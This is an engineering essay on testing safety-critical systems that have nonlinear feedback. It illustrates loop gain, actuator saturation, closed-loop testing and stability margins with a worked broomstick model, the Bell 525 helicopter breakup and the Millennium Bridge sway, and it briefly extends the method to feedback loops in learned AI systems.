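# Testing safety-critical systems with nonlinear feedback: worst-case inputs, typical inputs and their effects over time

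## How harmless inputs combine in a system with feedback

In a system with feedback, the output changes the input the system receives later. A thermostat, for example, turns on a heater that warms the room, and the room's temperature then determines whether the heater stays on. Engineers have used feedback since the steam engine, whose governor closed the throttle as the engine sped up, and they now depend on it in aircraft, power grids, chemical plants and the protocols that control internet traffic. Feedback keeps a machine close to its target despite disturbances and imprecise parts. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a control engineering textbook, describes both the benefits of feedback and its drawback, which is that it can make a system oscillate or run away.

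Harmful combinations of harmless inputs matter most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or cause very large losses. The simplest way to test such a system is to check the result of each input separately against the requirement. This can miss harm in a system with feedback, because each output changes the conditions for the next input, so an input that is harmless today may be harmful tomorrow. People walking on London's Millennium Bridge reacted to its sideways sway in a way that increased it, though no single footstep was dangerous. A chatbot and its user also form a feedback loop, since each reply affects what the user writes or does next.

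### State, feedback loops and loop gain

The state of a system is everything about it at a given moment that affects how it responds to the next input. A car's speed is part of its state, because the same press on the brake stops a slow car within a few metres and a fast one only after a hundred. FBSwiki's *System Modeling* defines state as a set of variables that summarise the past in order to predict the future. A tester therefore needs only one test for different histories that lead to the same state, but separate tests for histories that lead to different states, even if the last input is identical.

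A system can also reach a state where failure is unavoidable before anything has gone wrong. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, illustrate this with a car that approaches stationary traffic at speed. For instance, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 60 metres to stop. If it is still at that speed 59 metres from the queue, it has hit nothing, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. A test that checks only for collisions would count that moment as a success.

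In a feedback loop, a system's output changes its later input. The loop gain is the factor by which one pass around the loop multiplies a small deviation. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker squeals because the sound returns a little louder on every pass.

Suppose a disturbance moves a quantity 1% away from its intended value, and each pass through the feedback loop multiplies the deviation by 1.05. The deviation is 1.05% after one pass, 1.63% after ten and about 131% after 100. If the factor is 0.95 instead, the deviation is 0.95% after one pass, 0.60% after ten and about 0.006% after 100.

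A tester who watches only one pass has to tell a growing deviation of 1.05% from a shrinking one of 0.95%, and a sensor with an error of a tenth of a percentage point will often confuse them. A 2% limit on the deviation does not help much either, because both systems meet it for 14 passes and the growing one first exceeds it on the fifteenth. After 100 passes the two deviations differ by a factor of about 22,000, and almost any instrument could tell them apart.

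The length of a test has to be counted in passes through the feedback loop, because the time per pass varies between systems. The control computers of the X-29, a research aircraft, updated their commands 80 times a second (Stein, 2003). If one update counts as one pass, 100 passes take a little over a second. A shop that reorders stock once a week, based on the previous week's sales, takes almost two years to complete 100 passes.

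The rule that deviations grow when the loop gain is above 1 and die away when it is below 1 is safe for simple loops like the one in the arithmetic, where each pass returns the deviation directly and multiplies it by a fixed number. Real loops delay signals and respond differently to slow and fast oscillations, so engineers follow an oscillation once round the loop and compare both its size and its timing when it returns. Åström and Murray give an example in which the simple rule fails. An oscillation of a certain frequency comes back exactly in step with itself and 12 times larger, yet the loop is stable, and lowering the gain far enough makes it unstable. They treat this as the exception, and reducing the gain normally does stabilise a loop.

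### A controller that can push only so hard

In real machinery, the factor that multiplies a deviation changes when the deviation becomes large enough. This is because an actuator, the device that carries out the controller's commands, such as a motor or a hydraulic ram, can push only so hard and move only so fast. Engineers call the limit on force saturation and the limit on speed a rate limit. With either limit, two inputs that are each harmless alone can be fatal together, as a small example shows.

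Take a process that is unstable by itself, such as a broomstick balanced upright on a hand: the further it leans, the faster it falls. Call the deviation x. Without any control, x grows at a rate equal to its own size, which multiplies it by about 2.7 in every unit of time. A controller pushes back with twice the deviation, but never harder than 1. A steady outside push, d, may act as well. Together these give

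dx/dt = x − sat(2x) + d

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and sat(2x) equals 2x as long as that lies between −1 and 1 and otherwise stays at the nearer limit.

The controller reaches its limit when x reaches 0.5, so for positive x there are two cases. Below 0.5 the equation becomes dx/dt = −x + d, and above 0.5 it becomes dx/dt = x − 1 + d. (For negative x everything is the mirror image.)

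A kick is a disturbance so brief that it changes x instantly. If a kick with no push leaves x below 0.5, the rate of change is −x and the deviation dies away. Between 0.5 and 1, the controller is already at maximum output, but the rate, x − 1, is still negative, so x falls back, slowly at first. Above 1, the process grows faster than the controller can counteract, and x never returns. A system at rest therefore recovers from any kick below 1.

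Now suppose there is a steady push d and no kick. From rest, x rises toward d, where its rate of change, −x + d, is zero. If d is below 0.5, the system survives, settling at x = d with the controller still below its limit. If d is above 0.5, x is still rising when the controller reaches its limit, and from then on the rate is x − 1 + d, which is positive and increasing.

A push of 0.3 and a kick of 0.5 are both well inside these limits. Under the push alone, the system moves gradually from 0 and settles at 0.3. The push also immediately lowers the point of no return from 1 to 0.7, where x − 1 + 0.3 is zero. Above 0.7, the deviation keeps growing for as long as the push lasts. The push therefore leaves 0.7 of room for a kick in the same direction when it begins, but only 0.4 once the system has settled.

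The outcome therefore depends on timing. After the push has acted for a time t, the deviation is 0.3(1 − e^(−t)). A kick of 0.5 takes the deviation past 0.7 if 0.3(1 − e^(−t)) is more than 0.2. This happens when e^(−t) is less than one third, so the push must have acted for more than ln 3, or about 1.1, time units before the kick.

| Kick arrives after the push has acted for | x before the kick | x just after | Outcome |
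|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | returns to 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.62 | returns to 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.69 | returns to 0.3, slowly |
| 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.71 | runs away |
| 3.0 | 0.29 | 0.79 | runs away |

Consider a tester who resets the system to rest before each input. The push passes, however long it lasts. The kick passes. Both pass even with half as much again added to each, since a kick of 0.75 is still below 1 and a push of 0.45 is still below 0.5. A more careful tester applies the push and the kick together, from rest, and that passes as well. No number of repetitions will change the result, because the failure requires the state that the push leaves behind, and the reset wipes it out. (Applying both at once *and* making both half as large again would produce a runaway. It would warn the tester that the combination is delicate, without showing that inputs of the permitted size can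 already cause the failure.)

The tester also has to keep watching after the kick. If the system has settled under the push and the kick then carries it to 0.8, the deviation one time unit later is still only about 0.97. If the requirement were that x stay below 5, the system would meet it for almost four time units after the kick, even though the kick had already made a violation certain. The states just after the kick differ by only 0.02 between the table rows where it arrives at 1.0 and at 1.2, but the outcome in each row depends on which side of 0.7 the state lies.

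Although the example is artificial, its mechanism is general. Stein argues that no controller of limited strength can stabilise an unstable process from every starting point, because some deviations will outgrow even its largest correction. The same holds for a controller of limited speed. Such systems are stable only within a region of attraction, the set of states from which they return to their resting state. Stein concludes that engineers must verify that the worst disturbances cannot drive the system out of that region. In the example, the region also moves when the push changes, so a map of it made with no push acting will be wrong for the system in service.

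Stein puts the X-29's instability at up to 6 per second in some flight conditions, which would make one time unit a sixth of a second. The delay that separates a harmless kick from a fatal one would then be under a fifth of a second.

### Why linear systems allow shortcuts

In a linear system, the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone, and scaling an input scales the response by the same factor. A spring balance behaves this way until its pointer reaches the end of the dial. Up to that point, two bags of flour together move the pointer by the sum of the distances each moves it alone. In a nonlinear system, responses generally don't add in this way.

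A linear system takes far less work to test. Suppose the same process had a controller of unlimited strength, so that dx/dt = −x + d at every size of deviation. A push of 0.3 alone never moves x beyond 0.3, and a kick of 0.5 alone never moves it beyond 0.5. Because the responses add, the two together never move x beyond 0.8, whenever the kick arrives, and x always returns to 0.3 afterwards. Two tests therefore cover every possible timing. A kick ten times larger has ten times the effect, so it needs no separate test. The tester can also use the measured response to a single kick to calculate the worst case, which is the most harmful sequence of pushes within any stated limit.

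With the controller's limit restored, this calculation is still exact until the kick. After that, it predicts that the deviation will return gradually to 0.3, but the actual deviation grows without bound.

When a system's responses don't add and scale with its inputs, a tester would in principle have to try combinations and orders of inputs, and there are too many to try them all. If an input can take ten values at each of 20 successive moments, there are 10^20 possible sequences, which would take about three million years to test at a million a second. Testers of nonlinear systems therefore have to choose which inputs to try, and how they choose matters a great deal.

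Engineers still use linear models all the time, for good reason. As IEEE's overview page *Linear systems* explains, few physical processes are linear over their whole range, but a linear model is accurate near an operating point. The danger is that tests with small inputs confirm the model without revealing where it stops being accurate. In the broomstick example, the system is perfectly linear while x stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so a thousand tests in that range would all agree with the linear prediction.

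Stein's simulation of the X-29 with rate-limited controls shows the same pattern. Small commands produced the response that a linear model predicts, including an overshoot of about 100%. Larger commands drove the controls to their maximum speed, and slightly larger ones made the simulated aircraft diverge. Extrapolating from the small commands would have predicted only a scaled-up version of the same curve.

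### Choosing the inputs, and closing the loop

A typical input is one drawn from the distribution that a system meets in ordinary use. For a car's brakes, that might be a gentle stop at a red light. A worst-case input is the most harmful one within a stated set of allowed inputs. For the same brakes, it might be an emergency stop on a wet downhill road with the heaviest load the manufacturer permits. The set needs limits because any machine will break under enough force, so an unbounded worst case is of no use to a tester.

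Worst-case and typical inputs each have their own tradition of testing. The first searches for the input that makes the system behave worst. Mandrioli (2022), in *Control-Theoretical Perspective on Feedback-Based Systems Testing*, traces this tradition in software to a 1979 definition of testing as running a program to find errors. Finding a failure proves that the system can fail, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it can't, unless the search covered every allowed input.

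The other tradition samples typical inputs to estimate how the system will behave in service. Mandrioli compares random sampling to measuring people's heights: a large enough random sample gives a good estimate of a country's average height but reveals little about the height of its tallest inhabitant. Similarly, a tester who samples ordinary use can estimate how often common failures occur, but may never see failures that require a rare combination of inputs.

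Testers choose separately whether to close the loop during the test. An open-loop test uses inputs that the system's outputs cannot change, like a theory exam in which a learner driver responds to filmed traffic. In a closed-loop test, the outputs affect later inputs, as they do on the road, where a steering mistake changes the situation the learner faces next.

A tester can easily open a feedback loop by accident. In Mandrioli's example of an autonomous car, when the software opens the throttle, the car accelerates and the measured speed must rise. A tester who feeds the software a speed recording from an earlier drive cuts the link between throttle and measured speed, so the software receives measurements that its own commands could not have produced. The tester can freely choose only the signals that come from outside the loop, such as the destination, the state of the road or the movement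 of an obstacle.

Testers in either tradition can work with the loop open or closed. In the broomstick example, an open-loop test feeds the controller values of x and checks that it responds with the correct push, which is 0.6 for a deviation of 0.3 and 1 for a deviation of 0.8. A tester could search every possible value of x for a wrong answer, or replay thousands of values recorded in ordinary service, and the controller would pass both tests. It meets its specification, and the failure comes from how the controller and the process act on each other.

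With the loop closed, a search that varies the delay between the push and the kick will find the runaway quickly, because the delay is the only thing left to vary in this small example. Sampling will find it if the runs include a long enough push and a kick in the same direction before the push ends. The chance of that depends entirely on how often this combination occurs in service. A closed-loop test will still miss the failure if the tester resets the controller and the process before every disturbance, because the reset clears the effect of the push before the kick arrives.

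Closed-loop tests are harder to set up than open-loop tests because the tester has to supply the rest of the loop, either as real equipment or as a simulation. A simulation that leaves out the actuator's limits would have missed the runaway too. The results are also harder to interpret, because a fault in one component makes the others behave incorrectly. Mandrioli describes a car whose steering software turns the wheels less than the route planner commands. The car strays from its path, the planner responds with a new path, and an observer of the whole system cannot easily tell whether the planning or the steering is wrong. An open-loop test is useful here because the tester can send the steering a fixed list of commands and measure the angle of the wheels.

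## Finding the feedback loops before choosing tests

If testers don't know about a path from the system's output back to its input, they will probably leave it out of the simulation and the test plan. They therefore need to list the feedback loops before they choose any inputs.

Testers can find feedback loops by first listing every output of the system, including incidental ones such as heat, vibration, delay and log entries. For each output, they write down what it changes, then what that change affects, and continue until the effect dies out or reaches one of the system's inputs. They record every path that reaches an input, with its links in order and a rough time for one pass. It helps to repeat the exercise backwards, by listing everything that could change each input and checking whether any of the system's outputs are on the list.

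Suppose software reorders a shop's stock each week based on the previous week's sales. If it orders too little, the shelf is empty by Thursday and the sales record understates what customers wanted, so the software orders too little again. This feedback loop runs through stored data. Feedback also passes through people, since customers who find the shelf empty may go elsewhere for good, while those who find it half empty may buy extra in case it runs out. If the supplier's software sets prices by the size of the shop's orders, the feedback also involves another automated system.

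### Drawing the control structure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method of hazard analysis called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) that includes a standard way to draw such loops. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) calls the method's central diagram a control structure.

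The diagram consists of boxes joined by arrows. Each box is a controller (a person, computer or organisation) or a process that something else controls, and many are both. Boxes with more authority are higher on the page, so an airliner's crew are above its automation, which is above its physical systems. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback, which here means only the information a controller receives about what it controls. A command and the resulting feedback form a loop.

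Drawing the diagram sometimes makes a flaw obvious. A controller may have to choose commands without the information it needs, or information may go to someone who can't act on it. Two controllers may be able to send conflicting commands to the same component with no way to detect the conflict.

The handbook's main example, an aircraft's wheel brakes, contains a feedback loop that would be easy to miss. A single control unit brakes automatically after landing and also pulses the brakes to stop a skid. During the pulsing, the measured wheel speed can momentarily drop to zero. If the unit's software treats zero as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, it won't brake, even though the aircraft is still rolling. A tester who replays wheel speeds from a landing without a skid will never see this failure, because the unit's own pulsing causes the misleading zero.

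After drawing the diagram, the analyst asks when each command would be dangerous. A command can cause harm if it is missing, if it is given at all, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. The analyst then works backwards from each of these cases to scenarios that could lead to it. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes, such as "wheel speed sensor failure", because such a list hides how several factors combine. They also describe STPA as a worst-case method. It identifies what could happen but does not estimate how often.

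The diagram shows who can send commands or information to whom, but Leveson and Thomas note that it does not typically capture purely physical relationships. When a vibrating seat shakes a pilot's arm, the effect is neither a command nor a report, so the analyst has to add it. This gap is a good reason to follow every output by hand as well.

### The Bell 525 accident

On 6 July 2016, a prototype of the Bell 525, a twin-engined helicopter, broke up during a test flight near Italy, Texas, killing both pilots. The 525 is fly-by-wire, which means computers read the pilots' controls and move the rotor blades accordingly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, published in January 2018, describes the accident almost second by second.

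The crew were practising recovery from the loss of one engine. Special software cut the power of both engines until together they produced only as much as one engine could. With less power, the rotor slows down. The pilot waits about a second, then lowers the collective, a lever that sets the pitch of all the main rotor blades at once. Flatter blades need less power, so the rotor speeds up again. The target was 103% of normal rotor speed, and the test plan required the crew to stop if the speed fell below 86%.

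They had already done this several times that day, at airspeeds from 102 to 175 knots. Each time they lowered the lever to around half its travel or below. Recovery took 3.4 seconds at 102 knots and 13 seconds at 175.

The last test was at 185 knots, the highest speed the helicopter was then allowed to fly. This time the crew stopped lowering the lever at 58% of its travel, and the rotor speed stayed near 92%. The cockpit display marked everything from 90% to 100% in green.

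| Seconds into the test | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | The crew stop lowering the lever, with the rotor near 92% |
| 6.5 | The pilots' seats are shaking at about 6 Hz, or six times a second |
| 7 | The same vibration has reached the controls |
| 11 | The seats shake at about ±2.5 G (2.5 times the acceleration of gravity); the rotor drops below 90% and the vibration weakens |
| 12 | An engineer watching the data on the ground calls "knock it off" |
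| 13.5 | The rotor starts to speed up from 86%, and the vibration grows again as it nears 92% |
| 16 to 17.5 | The lever goes up and the rotor slows |
| 18 | The rotor is below 80% |
| 21 | The blades, now flapping far out of their normal plane, cut off the tail boom |

The vibration began in the rotor, whose blades can swing slightly forwards and backwards as they turn. In what engineers call the scissors mode, neighbouring blades swing together and apart, shaking the helicopter at 6.8 Hz when the rotor is at full speed and at 6.2 Hz when it is at 92%. Rotor & Wing's *Breaking Down the Bell 525 Crash Report* (2018) describes how the vibration rocked the rotor mast back and forth, then bent the fuselage so that its nose and tail moved up and down, moving the pilots' seats with it.

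Two feedback loops then strengthened the vibration. One ran through the pilot's arm. The shaking seat moved the arm, the arm moved the collective lever, and the flight computers passed the movement to the blades as a command. This changed the rotor's lift six times a second, which shook the seat harder.

The other loop ran through the attitude and heading reference system, a sensor that measures the helicopter's movements so that the computers can correct for disturbances. It was designed for slow disturbances such as gusts of wind. At 6 Hz, the automatic corrections moved the rotor controls as if someone were stirring the control stick, which drove the scissors mode further. The NTSB could not determine from the flight data how much each loop contributed.

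The vibration also disrupted the feedback loop that the crew needed to recover. They had to notice that the rotor was slow, then either lower the lever further or switch off the simulated engine failure. Shaking at around 6 Hz makes displays hard to read, and the NTSB cites research in which reading suffered at amplitudes as low as 0.1 G. The warning tone for a slow rotor was also used for at least 21 other messages. The production software would have restored full power automatically once rotor speed fell below 90%, but Bell had removed that safeguard because its tests involved lower rotor speeds.

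Nobody knows why the crew stopped at 58%, partly because the cockpit recorder wasn't working. Other Bell test pilots thought the crew had become more cautious with the lever as the airspeed rose. They also told investigators that flying at 92% or 93% was not abnormal in this manoeuvre.

### What Bell had and had not tested

Bell's engineers knew that a pilot's arm can pass vibration into the controls. For the cyclic, the stick that tilts the rotor, they had shaken pilots from side to side on a shake table, measured how the stick moved, and written software filters to remove some of that movement. They had not shaken a pilot vertically with a hand on the collective lever, although this was the first helicopter with a side-stick collective, and the software had no filter for that lever. Bell's computer model of the helicopter left out both the scissors mode and the vertical path through the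 arm.

The engineers said that past experience had never shown a need to filter the collective. A filter that removes fast movements can also delay the slower ones, at 1 to 2 Hz, that the pilot uses to fly the helicopter.

The flight tests had a gap in the same place. Bell had flown continuously at 100% and 103% rotor speed with both engines working, and down to 90% with neither working. It had never flown continuously below 100% on one engine, because the engineers expected the rotor to pass through that range quickly. They disagreed on how long the rotor could stay at one speed and still count as passing through. One told the NTSB that five seconds was too long, while others put the limit at 30 seconds. The green range on the display came from an older model, the Bell 429. Pilots had kept that helicopter between 88% and 96% rotor speed for about 20 seconds at a time without trouble, but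 at only 129 to 135 knots.

The scissors mode had already appeared in two earlier tests of the 525, during hard banked turns at 145 to 152 knots with the rotor at 100%, and had died away as soon as the load on the blades fell. The test at 175 knots on the day of the accident had taken the rotor down to about 90% and back up to 97%, passing through 92% without staying there. AIN's *NTSB: Severe Vibration Triggered Bell 525 Breakup* (2018) quotes Bell's explanation, an "unanticipated combination" of very high airspeed and a rotor that remained slow. As with the push and the kick in the broomstick example, the effect of the disturbance depended on the state the system was in when it occurred.

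A list of feedback loops might not have prevented the accident, but it should at least have put the pilot's arm on the test plan, since Bell had already dealt with the same path for the cyclic. An STPA diagram would also have shown the attitude sensor's loop, which consists of ordinary measurements and commands, though not how the loop would behave at 6 Hz. Predicting the failure itself would have been harder. Bell's control laws engineer told investigators that shake tests would have given a better model of the arm, but that the team might still not have known to include the aerodynamics of the scissors mode. The engineer suggested instead trying low rotor speeds at low airspeed first and working upwards from there.

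### The gain of one link and the gain of a loop

The NTSB calculated that the collective lever moved 0.2 inch, on average, for every G of vibration at the pilot's seat. This number describes only the link from the seat to the lever, not the gain of the whole loop. *Impact of Design and Operational Parameters on Helicopter Vertical Bounce* (Muscarello, Zanoni and Quaranta, 2023) analyses a related vibration that also passes through the pilot's arm. In its model, the loop gain is the product of three things: how far the lever moves for a given vibration, how much the blade pitch changes when the lever moves, and how strongly the helicopter accelerates when the blade pitch changes.

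For the 525, the last two combine into a single number, the G of seat vibration that each inch of lever movement produces at 6 Hz. Suppose it were 4. A seat vibration of 1 G would move the lever 0.2 inch, which would produce 0.8 G in return, so this loop alone could not keep the vibration going. If the number were 6, the same vibration would return as 1.2 G and would grow if it came back in step. The arm moves the lever 0.2 inch per G in both cases, so the dividing line is 5 G per inch.

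The NTSB gives no figure for that half of the loop. It treats the arm's positive gain near 6 Hz as a sign of instability, but the gain of one link isn't enough to establish that the whole loop is unstable. The recorded growth of the vibration is better evidence that something was amplifying it. Between 5 and 11 seconds into the test, the shaking at the seat grew from less than 0.1 G to more than 1 G. At six cycles a second, that is at least a tenfold increase in about 36 cycles, or an average of 6% or more per cycle. This growth was the combined effect of the airflow, the rotor and both loops, so it can't be divided among them.

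Testing the parts separately would not have been enough either. In Muscarello and colleagues' model of a 12-tonne helicopter, the rotor and the pilot's arm are each heavily damped, so a vibration in either one soon dies out, but the two are unstable when joined together. A shake table can still measure the arm's part of the loop safely on the ground. Engineers then have to multiply the result by the helicopter's response at the relevant airspeed and rotor speed, and Bell's model did not contain the vibration that mattered at 185 knots and 92% rotor speed.

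### What Bell changed

Bell weakened both loops. It added a filter to the collective that lets slow lever movements through and reduces fast ones, and it adjusted the attitude sensor's filters so that the computers respond less to vibration at 6 Hz. Such filters help even if nobody knows the other gains precisely. If the collective filter passed only a fifth of the lever's movement at 6 Hz, for instance, the gain of the loop through the arm would drop to a fifth of its former value.

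Bell's engineers also ran the missing shake tests, with pilots holding a side-stick collective, and corrected the computer model using data from the accident and other flights. The company began recording cockpit audio and video on the 525's test flights and appointed a safety officer for the test programme.

Other changes still planned when the NTSB published its report included a distinct warning tone for a slow rotor, a separate warning light, larger figures on the display, stronger cues through the feel of the lever, and an automatic exit from the simulated engine failure. Bell also planned to fly on simulated single-engine power with the rotor between 95% and 100%. The vibration had started at 92%, below that range, so those flights would not directly test the fixes in the condition that had caused the accident.

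Flight tests resumed in July 2017. The helicopter was still awaiting certification in August 2026, according to Australian Flying's *Relentless out in the cold as certification nears* (2026).

### Loops to look for in a learned system

The same procedure applies to learned systems, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote, but the list of outputs is different. Many learned systems produce text, which people can read, databases can store and other software can act on. The times in the table are rough and depend on the system.

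| Output | What it changes | How it returns as an input | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as steering a car | The physical or digital world around the system | Later sensor readings, web pages or files | Fractions of a second to minutes |
| Replies to a user | What the user believes, feels or does | The user's next message | Seconds to days |
| Notes written to memory | The stored record | The system reads the notes during a later task | Minutes to weeks |
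| Text, images or decisions that someone collects as training data | The next version of the system | The new version's behaviour, which shapes the data collected after that | Weeks to years |
| Messages or files sent to other AI agents | What those agents do | Their replies, or their changes to shared files | Seconds to hours |

The last column gives the minimum test length for each loop. A loop that takes months to complete one pass cannot show up in an afternoon of conversations, however many the tester runs in parallel.

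Each row is only a prompt, and the tester has to replace it with the actual path in their system. Leveson and Thomas give similar advice about labeling the arrows in a control structure, where "wheel speed" is useful and "feedback" is not. For an AI agent, "memory" is too vague to test. A more useful description is "The agent saves a summary after each task and loads the last five summaries before the next one." From this, the tester can work out that the test needs at least seven tasks in a row, because the first summary is still loaded before the sixth task and is first left out before the seventh.

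Paths can also cross from one row to another. For example, one agent might save a mistaken note, a second agent might edit a shared file based on that note, and the first agent might later treat the edited file as independent confirmation. A tester who examined each agent's memory separately would see each agent handling its inputs correctly.

Testers can check their list by planting a harmless, distinctive phrase in one of the system's outputs. If the phrase later appears among the inputs, a path connects the two, even if the list omits it. This works well for paths that copy text, such as stored notes and shared files. It fails when the signal changes form on the way, as in the Bell 525, where vibration in the seat became movement of a lever. Similarly, a reply that makes a user more anxious may change the user's next message even if that message repeats none of the reply's words.

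## Measuring how close each loop is to instability

After listing a system's feedback loops, testers need to know which ones are close to becoming unstable. A loop's stability margin is how much its gain or delay can increase before deviations grow instead of dying away. For example, a loop that becomes unstable when its gain rises by half has a gain margin of 1.5. In ordinary use, a loop with a small margin can look as steady as one with a large margin, because both recover from small disturbances. But the loop with the small margin often recovers more slowly, and testers can measure its recovery time.

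London's Millennium Bridge illustrates how to measure a feedback loop's closeness to instability. Its loop is simple, engineers measured it with real crowds, and it behaves almost linearly when the movements are small.

### How people walking out of step push a bridge sideways

The bridge opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, written by two engineers from Arup, which engineered the bridge, reports that the deck swayed sideways when a large crowd was walking and settled when people left or stopped, and that some pedestrians had to hold on to the balustrades. The bridge closed two days later.

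A walker pushes mainly downwards, but also slightly to the left with the left foot and to the right with the right foot. Engineers had assumed that these sideways pushes would largely cancel in a crowd whose steps were not coordinated. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains why they stop cancelling once the bridge deck moves.

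If two people each put a foot down at the same moment, one the left and the other the right, and their legs slant outwards by the same amount, their sideways pushes on the deck are equal and opposite. If the deck then moves a little to the left, it takes both feet with it while the walkers' bodies lag behind. The left leg slants more and pushes harder, while the right leg becomes more upright and pushes less. The net push is to the left, the direction the deck is already moving.

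A push in the direction of motion adds energy, while damping, the friction-like effect that makes a sway die out, removes it. So on average, each walker cancels some of the bridge's damping, even if no two people walk in step.

The effect varies widely around this average, and at some combinations of walking pace and sway frequency, a walker takes energy out of the bridge. It also depends on how people keep their balance. In one of Belykh and colleagues' simulations, a walker who placed each foot according to their speed relative to the deck reduced the sway, while one who used their speed relative to the ground increased it. Limited laboratory evidence suggests that real people use their speed relative to the ground. Over the whole range of simulated frequencies, the walkers added more energy than they removed.

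### Calculating the critical crowd

Belykh and colleagues express the effect of a crowd in one line:

total damping = c0 + N × s

where c0 is the bridge's own damping, N is the number of walkers and s is the average contribution of each walker, which is negative. The total reaches zero at a critical crowd of

N = −c0/s

With fewer people than this, a sway dies away. With more, it grows.

Arup measured the force that walkers added on the bridge itself. Newland, who advised the bridge's trust during the repairs, describes the method in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*. A fixed number of people walked back and forth along one span while engineers recorded the deck's acceleration. The engineers already knew the damping, so they could calculate the added force from the balance of energy. This force was roughly proportional to the deck's sideways speed. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge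 Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give Arup's working value as 300 newtons per person for each metre per second of deck speed.

Someone at the middle of a span has more effect than someone near either end, where the deck hardly moves. For a span that sways in a smooth arc, averaging over all positions halves the figure, so s is −150 newton-seconds per metre (Ns/m).

The other half of the calculation is the bridge's own damping. Engineers state damping as a percentage of critical damping, the amount that would just prevent a structure from swinging past its resting position. In June 2000, Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) put the measured value at around 1%. Models of the bridge, such as the one in *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (2008), use a sway frequency of 1.03 Hz,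 which fits the north span, and an effective moving mass of 113,000 kg. These give

c0 = 4π × 0.01 × 1.03 × 113,000 ≈ 14,630 Ns/m

and a critical crowd of 14,630/150, or about 98 people.

The real north span remained stable for longer. Newland reports that in Arup's test, the acceleration rose only slightly as the engineers added walkers, until there were 166. Then the sway suddenly became violent enough to stop the test. The north span can hold perhaps 700 people.

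The damping figure is probably the weakest part of the calculation. It is a round number for the whole bridge, and the critical crowd size is proportional to it. A threshold of 166 people would require damping of 1.7%, while the figure of about 2% assumed in Belykh and colleagues' simulations would put the threshold at 195. Low and Burnton warn that designers are unlikely to know a bridge's damping with much confidence. They also use 300 for every sway frequency only until someone has tested a wider range. This kind of calculation can show that a bridge might have a problem, but its owner needs a measurement to know how many people it can carry.

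The size of a footbridge's sway is a poor guide to how close the bridge is to instability. On the Pedro and Inês footbridge in Portugal, 73 people produced a sideways acceleration of at most 0.2 m/s², while 145 people produced 1.2 m/s². Scaling up the first result in proportion to the number of people would have given about 0.4 m/s².

### Whether the crowd fell into step

Arup's engineers explained the sway differently in Ingenia. They wrote that when some people happen to step together, the deck moves slightly, people find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, and their pushes then line up and strengthen it. This became a standard example of synchronisation, in which many separate rhythms lock together. The 2008 model works this way and predicts that the bridge becomes unstable with 73 walkers. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016), an earlier paper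 that Belykh also co-wrote, still held that walkers had to lock in to the bridge's movement for the wobble to become large.

Belykh and colleagues now argue that any synchronisation is a result of the sway. They found about 30 bridges that had swayed under crowds, with little evidence that people on them were walking in step. On Japan's Toda Park Bridge, researchers estimated from video that at most 20% of people were in step. The well-known footage from London shows heads and shoulders moving together, but this doesn't prove that feet were landing together. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two kinds of sway at once, at 0.53 and 0.77 Hz, and neither matched the average walking pace.

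The researchers also simulated three kinds of walker. The first kind could not change the timing of their steps, yet the bridge still became unstable. The third kind synchronised very easily, but the bridge still began to sway before their steps synchronised. The 2016 paper had also used this third kind, but it simulated each crowd at a fixed size for a long time. The new simulations added people one by one, as Arup had done on the bridge, so the order of events was visible.

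Simulations show that a crowd can make a bridge unstable without synchronising, though they can't establish how people were walking on the opening day. This affects which bridges to test. Arup's own tests found no lower limit to the frequencies at risk. If synchronisation were the cause, a bridge that sways at 0.4 Hz would be safe, because people step sideways about once a second and hardly anyone would slow down enough to match it.

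Engineers can measure the margin without knowing which account is right, because in both accounts the walkers' push grows with the deck's speed and each additional walker cancels some of the damping.

### Measuring the margin in steps

A safer way to find the threshold is to measure how quickly a small sway dies away. According to Newland, the net damping falls in proportion to the number of walkers, so the rate of decay does too. The table illustrates this for a span that sways at 1.03 Hz, with 1.7% damping and a threshold of 166 walkers.

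| Walkers | Decay rate (per second) | What happens to a small sway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.110 | halves in 6 seconds |
| 50 | 0.077 | halves in 9 seconds |
| 100 | 0.044 | halves in 16 seconds |
| 150 | 0.011 | halves in 65 seconds |
| 166 | 0 | continues at the same size |
| 180 | −0.009 | doubles in 75 seconds |

The first three rows are enough to find the threshold without putting 166 people on the bridge, because the decay rate falls along a straight line that reaches zero at 166.

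The same method works for other loops. The tester starts with a low load, gives the system a small push, and records how fast the deviation shrinks once the push stops. They repeat this at successively higher loads, then plot the decay rate against the load and extend the line to zero. Instead of the load, they can increase the gain (by making a controller respond more strongly) or the delay (by holding back its commands), though the decay rate may not fall in such a straight line.

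Measurements close to the threshold give better estimates of it. Suppose the tester on this bridge measures the decay rate exactly with no walkers, but is wrong by 5% at the next step. If that step has 50 walkers, the estimated threshold could be anywhere from 149 to 188 walkers. If it has 100, the range narrows to 161 to 172. However, testing closer to the threshold is riskier. It also takes longer because the sway decays more slowly, and a sway that takes a minute to halve needs several minutes of recording.

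The deliberate push is important because instability can be slow to appear without one. Low and Burnton report that when Arup put more than the critical number of people on the bridge, the instability didn't always start immediately and sometimes seemed to need a trigger, possibly a gust of wind. Even once it starts, the sway grows slowly near the threshold. If a tester added one walker every 20 seconds to the bridge in the table, a small sway would not grow tenfold until the crowd was about 18 people over the critical number. A test that adds people until the deck visibly moves will therefore tend to overestimate the safe number, and Arup's 166 may be somewhat high.

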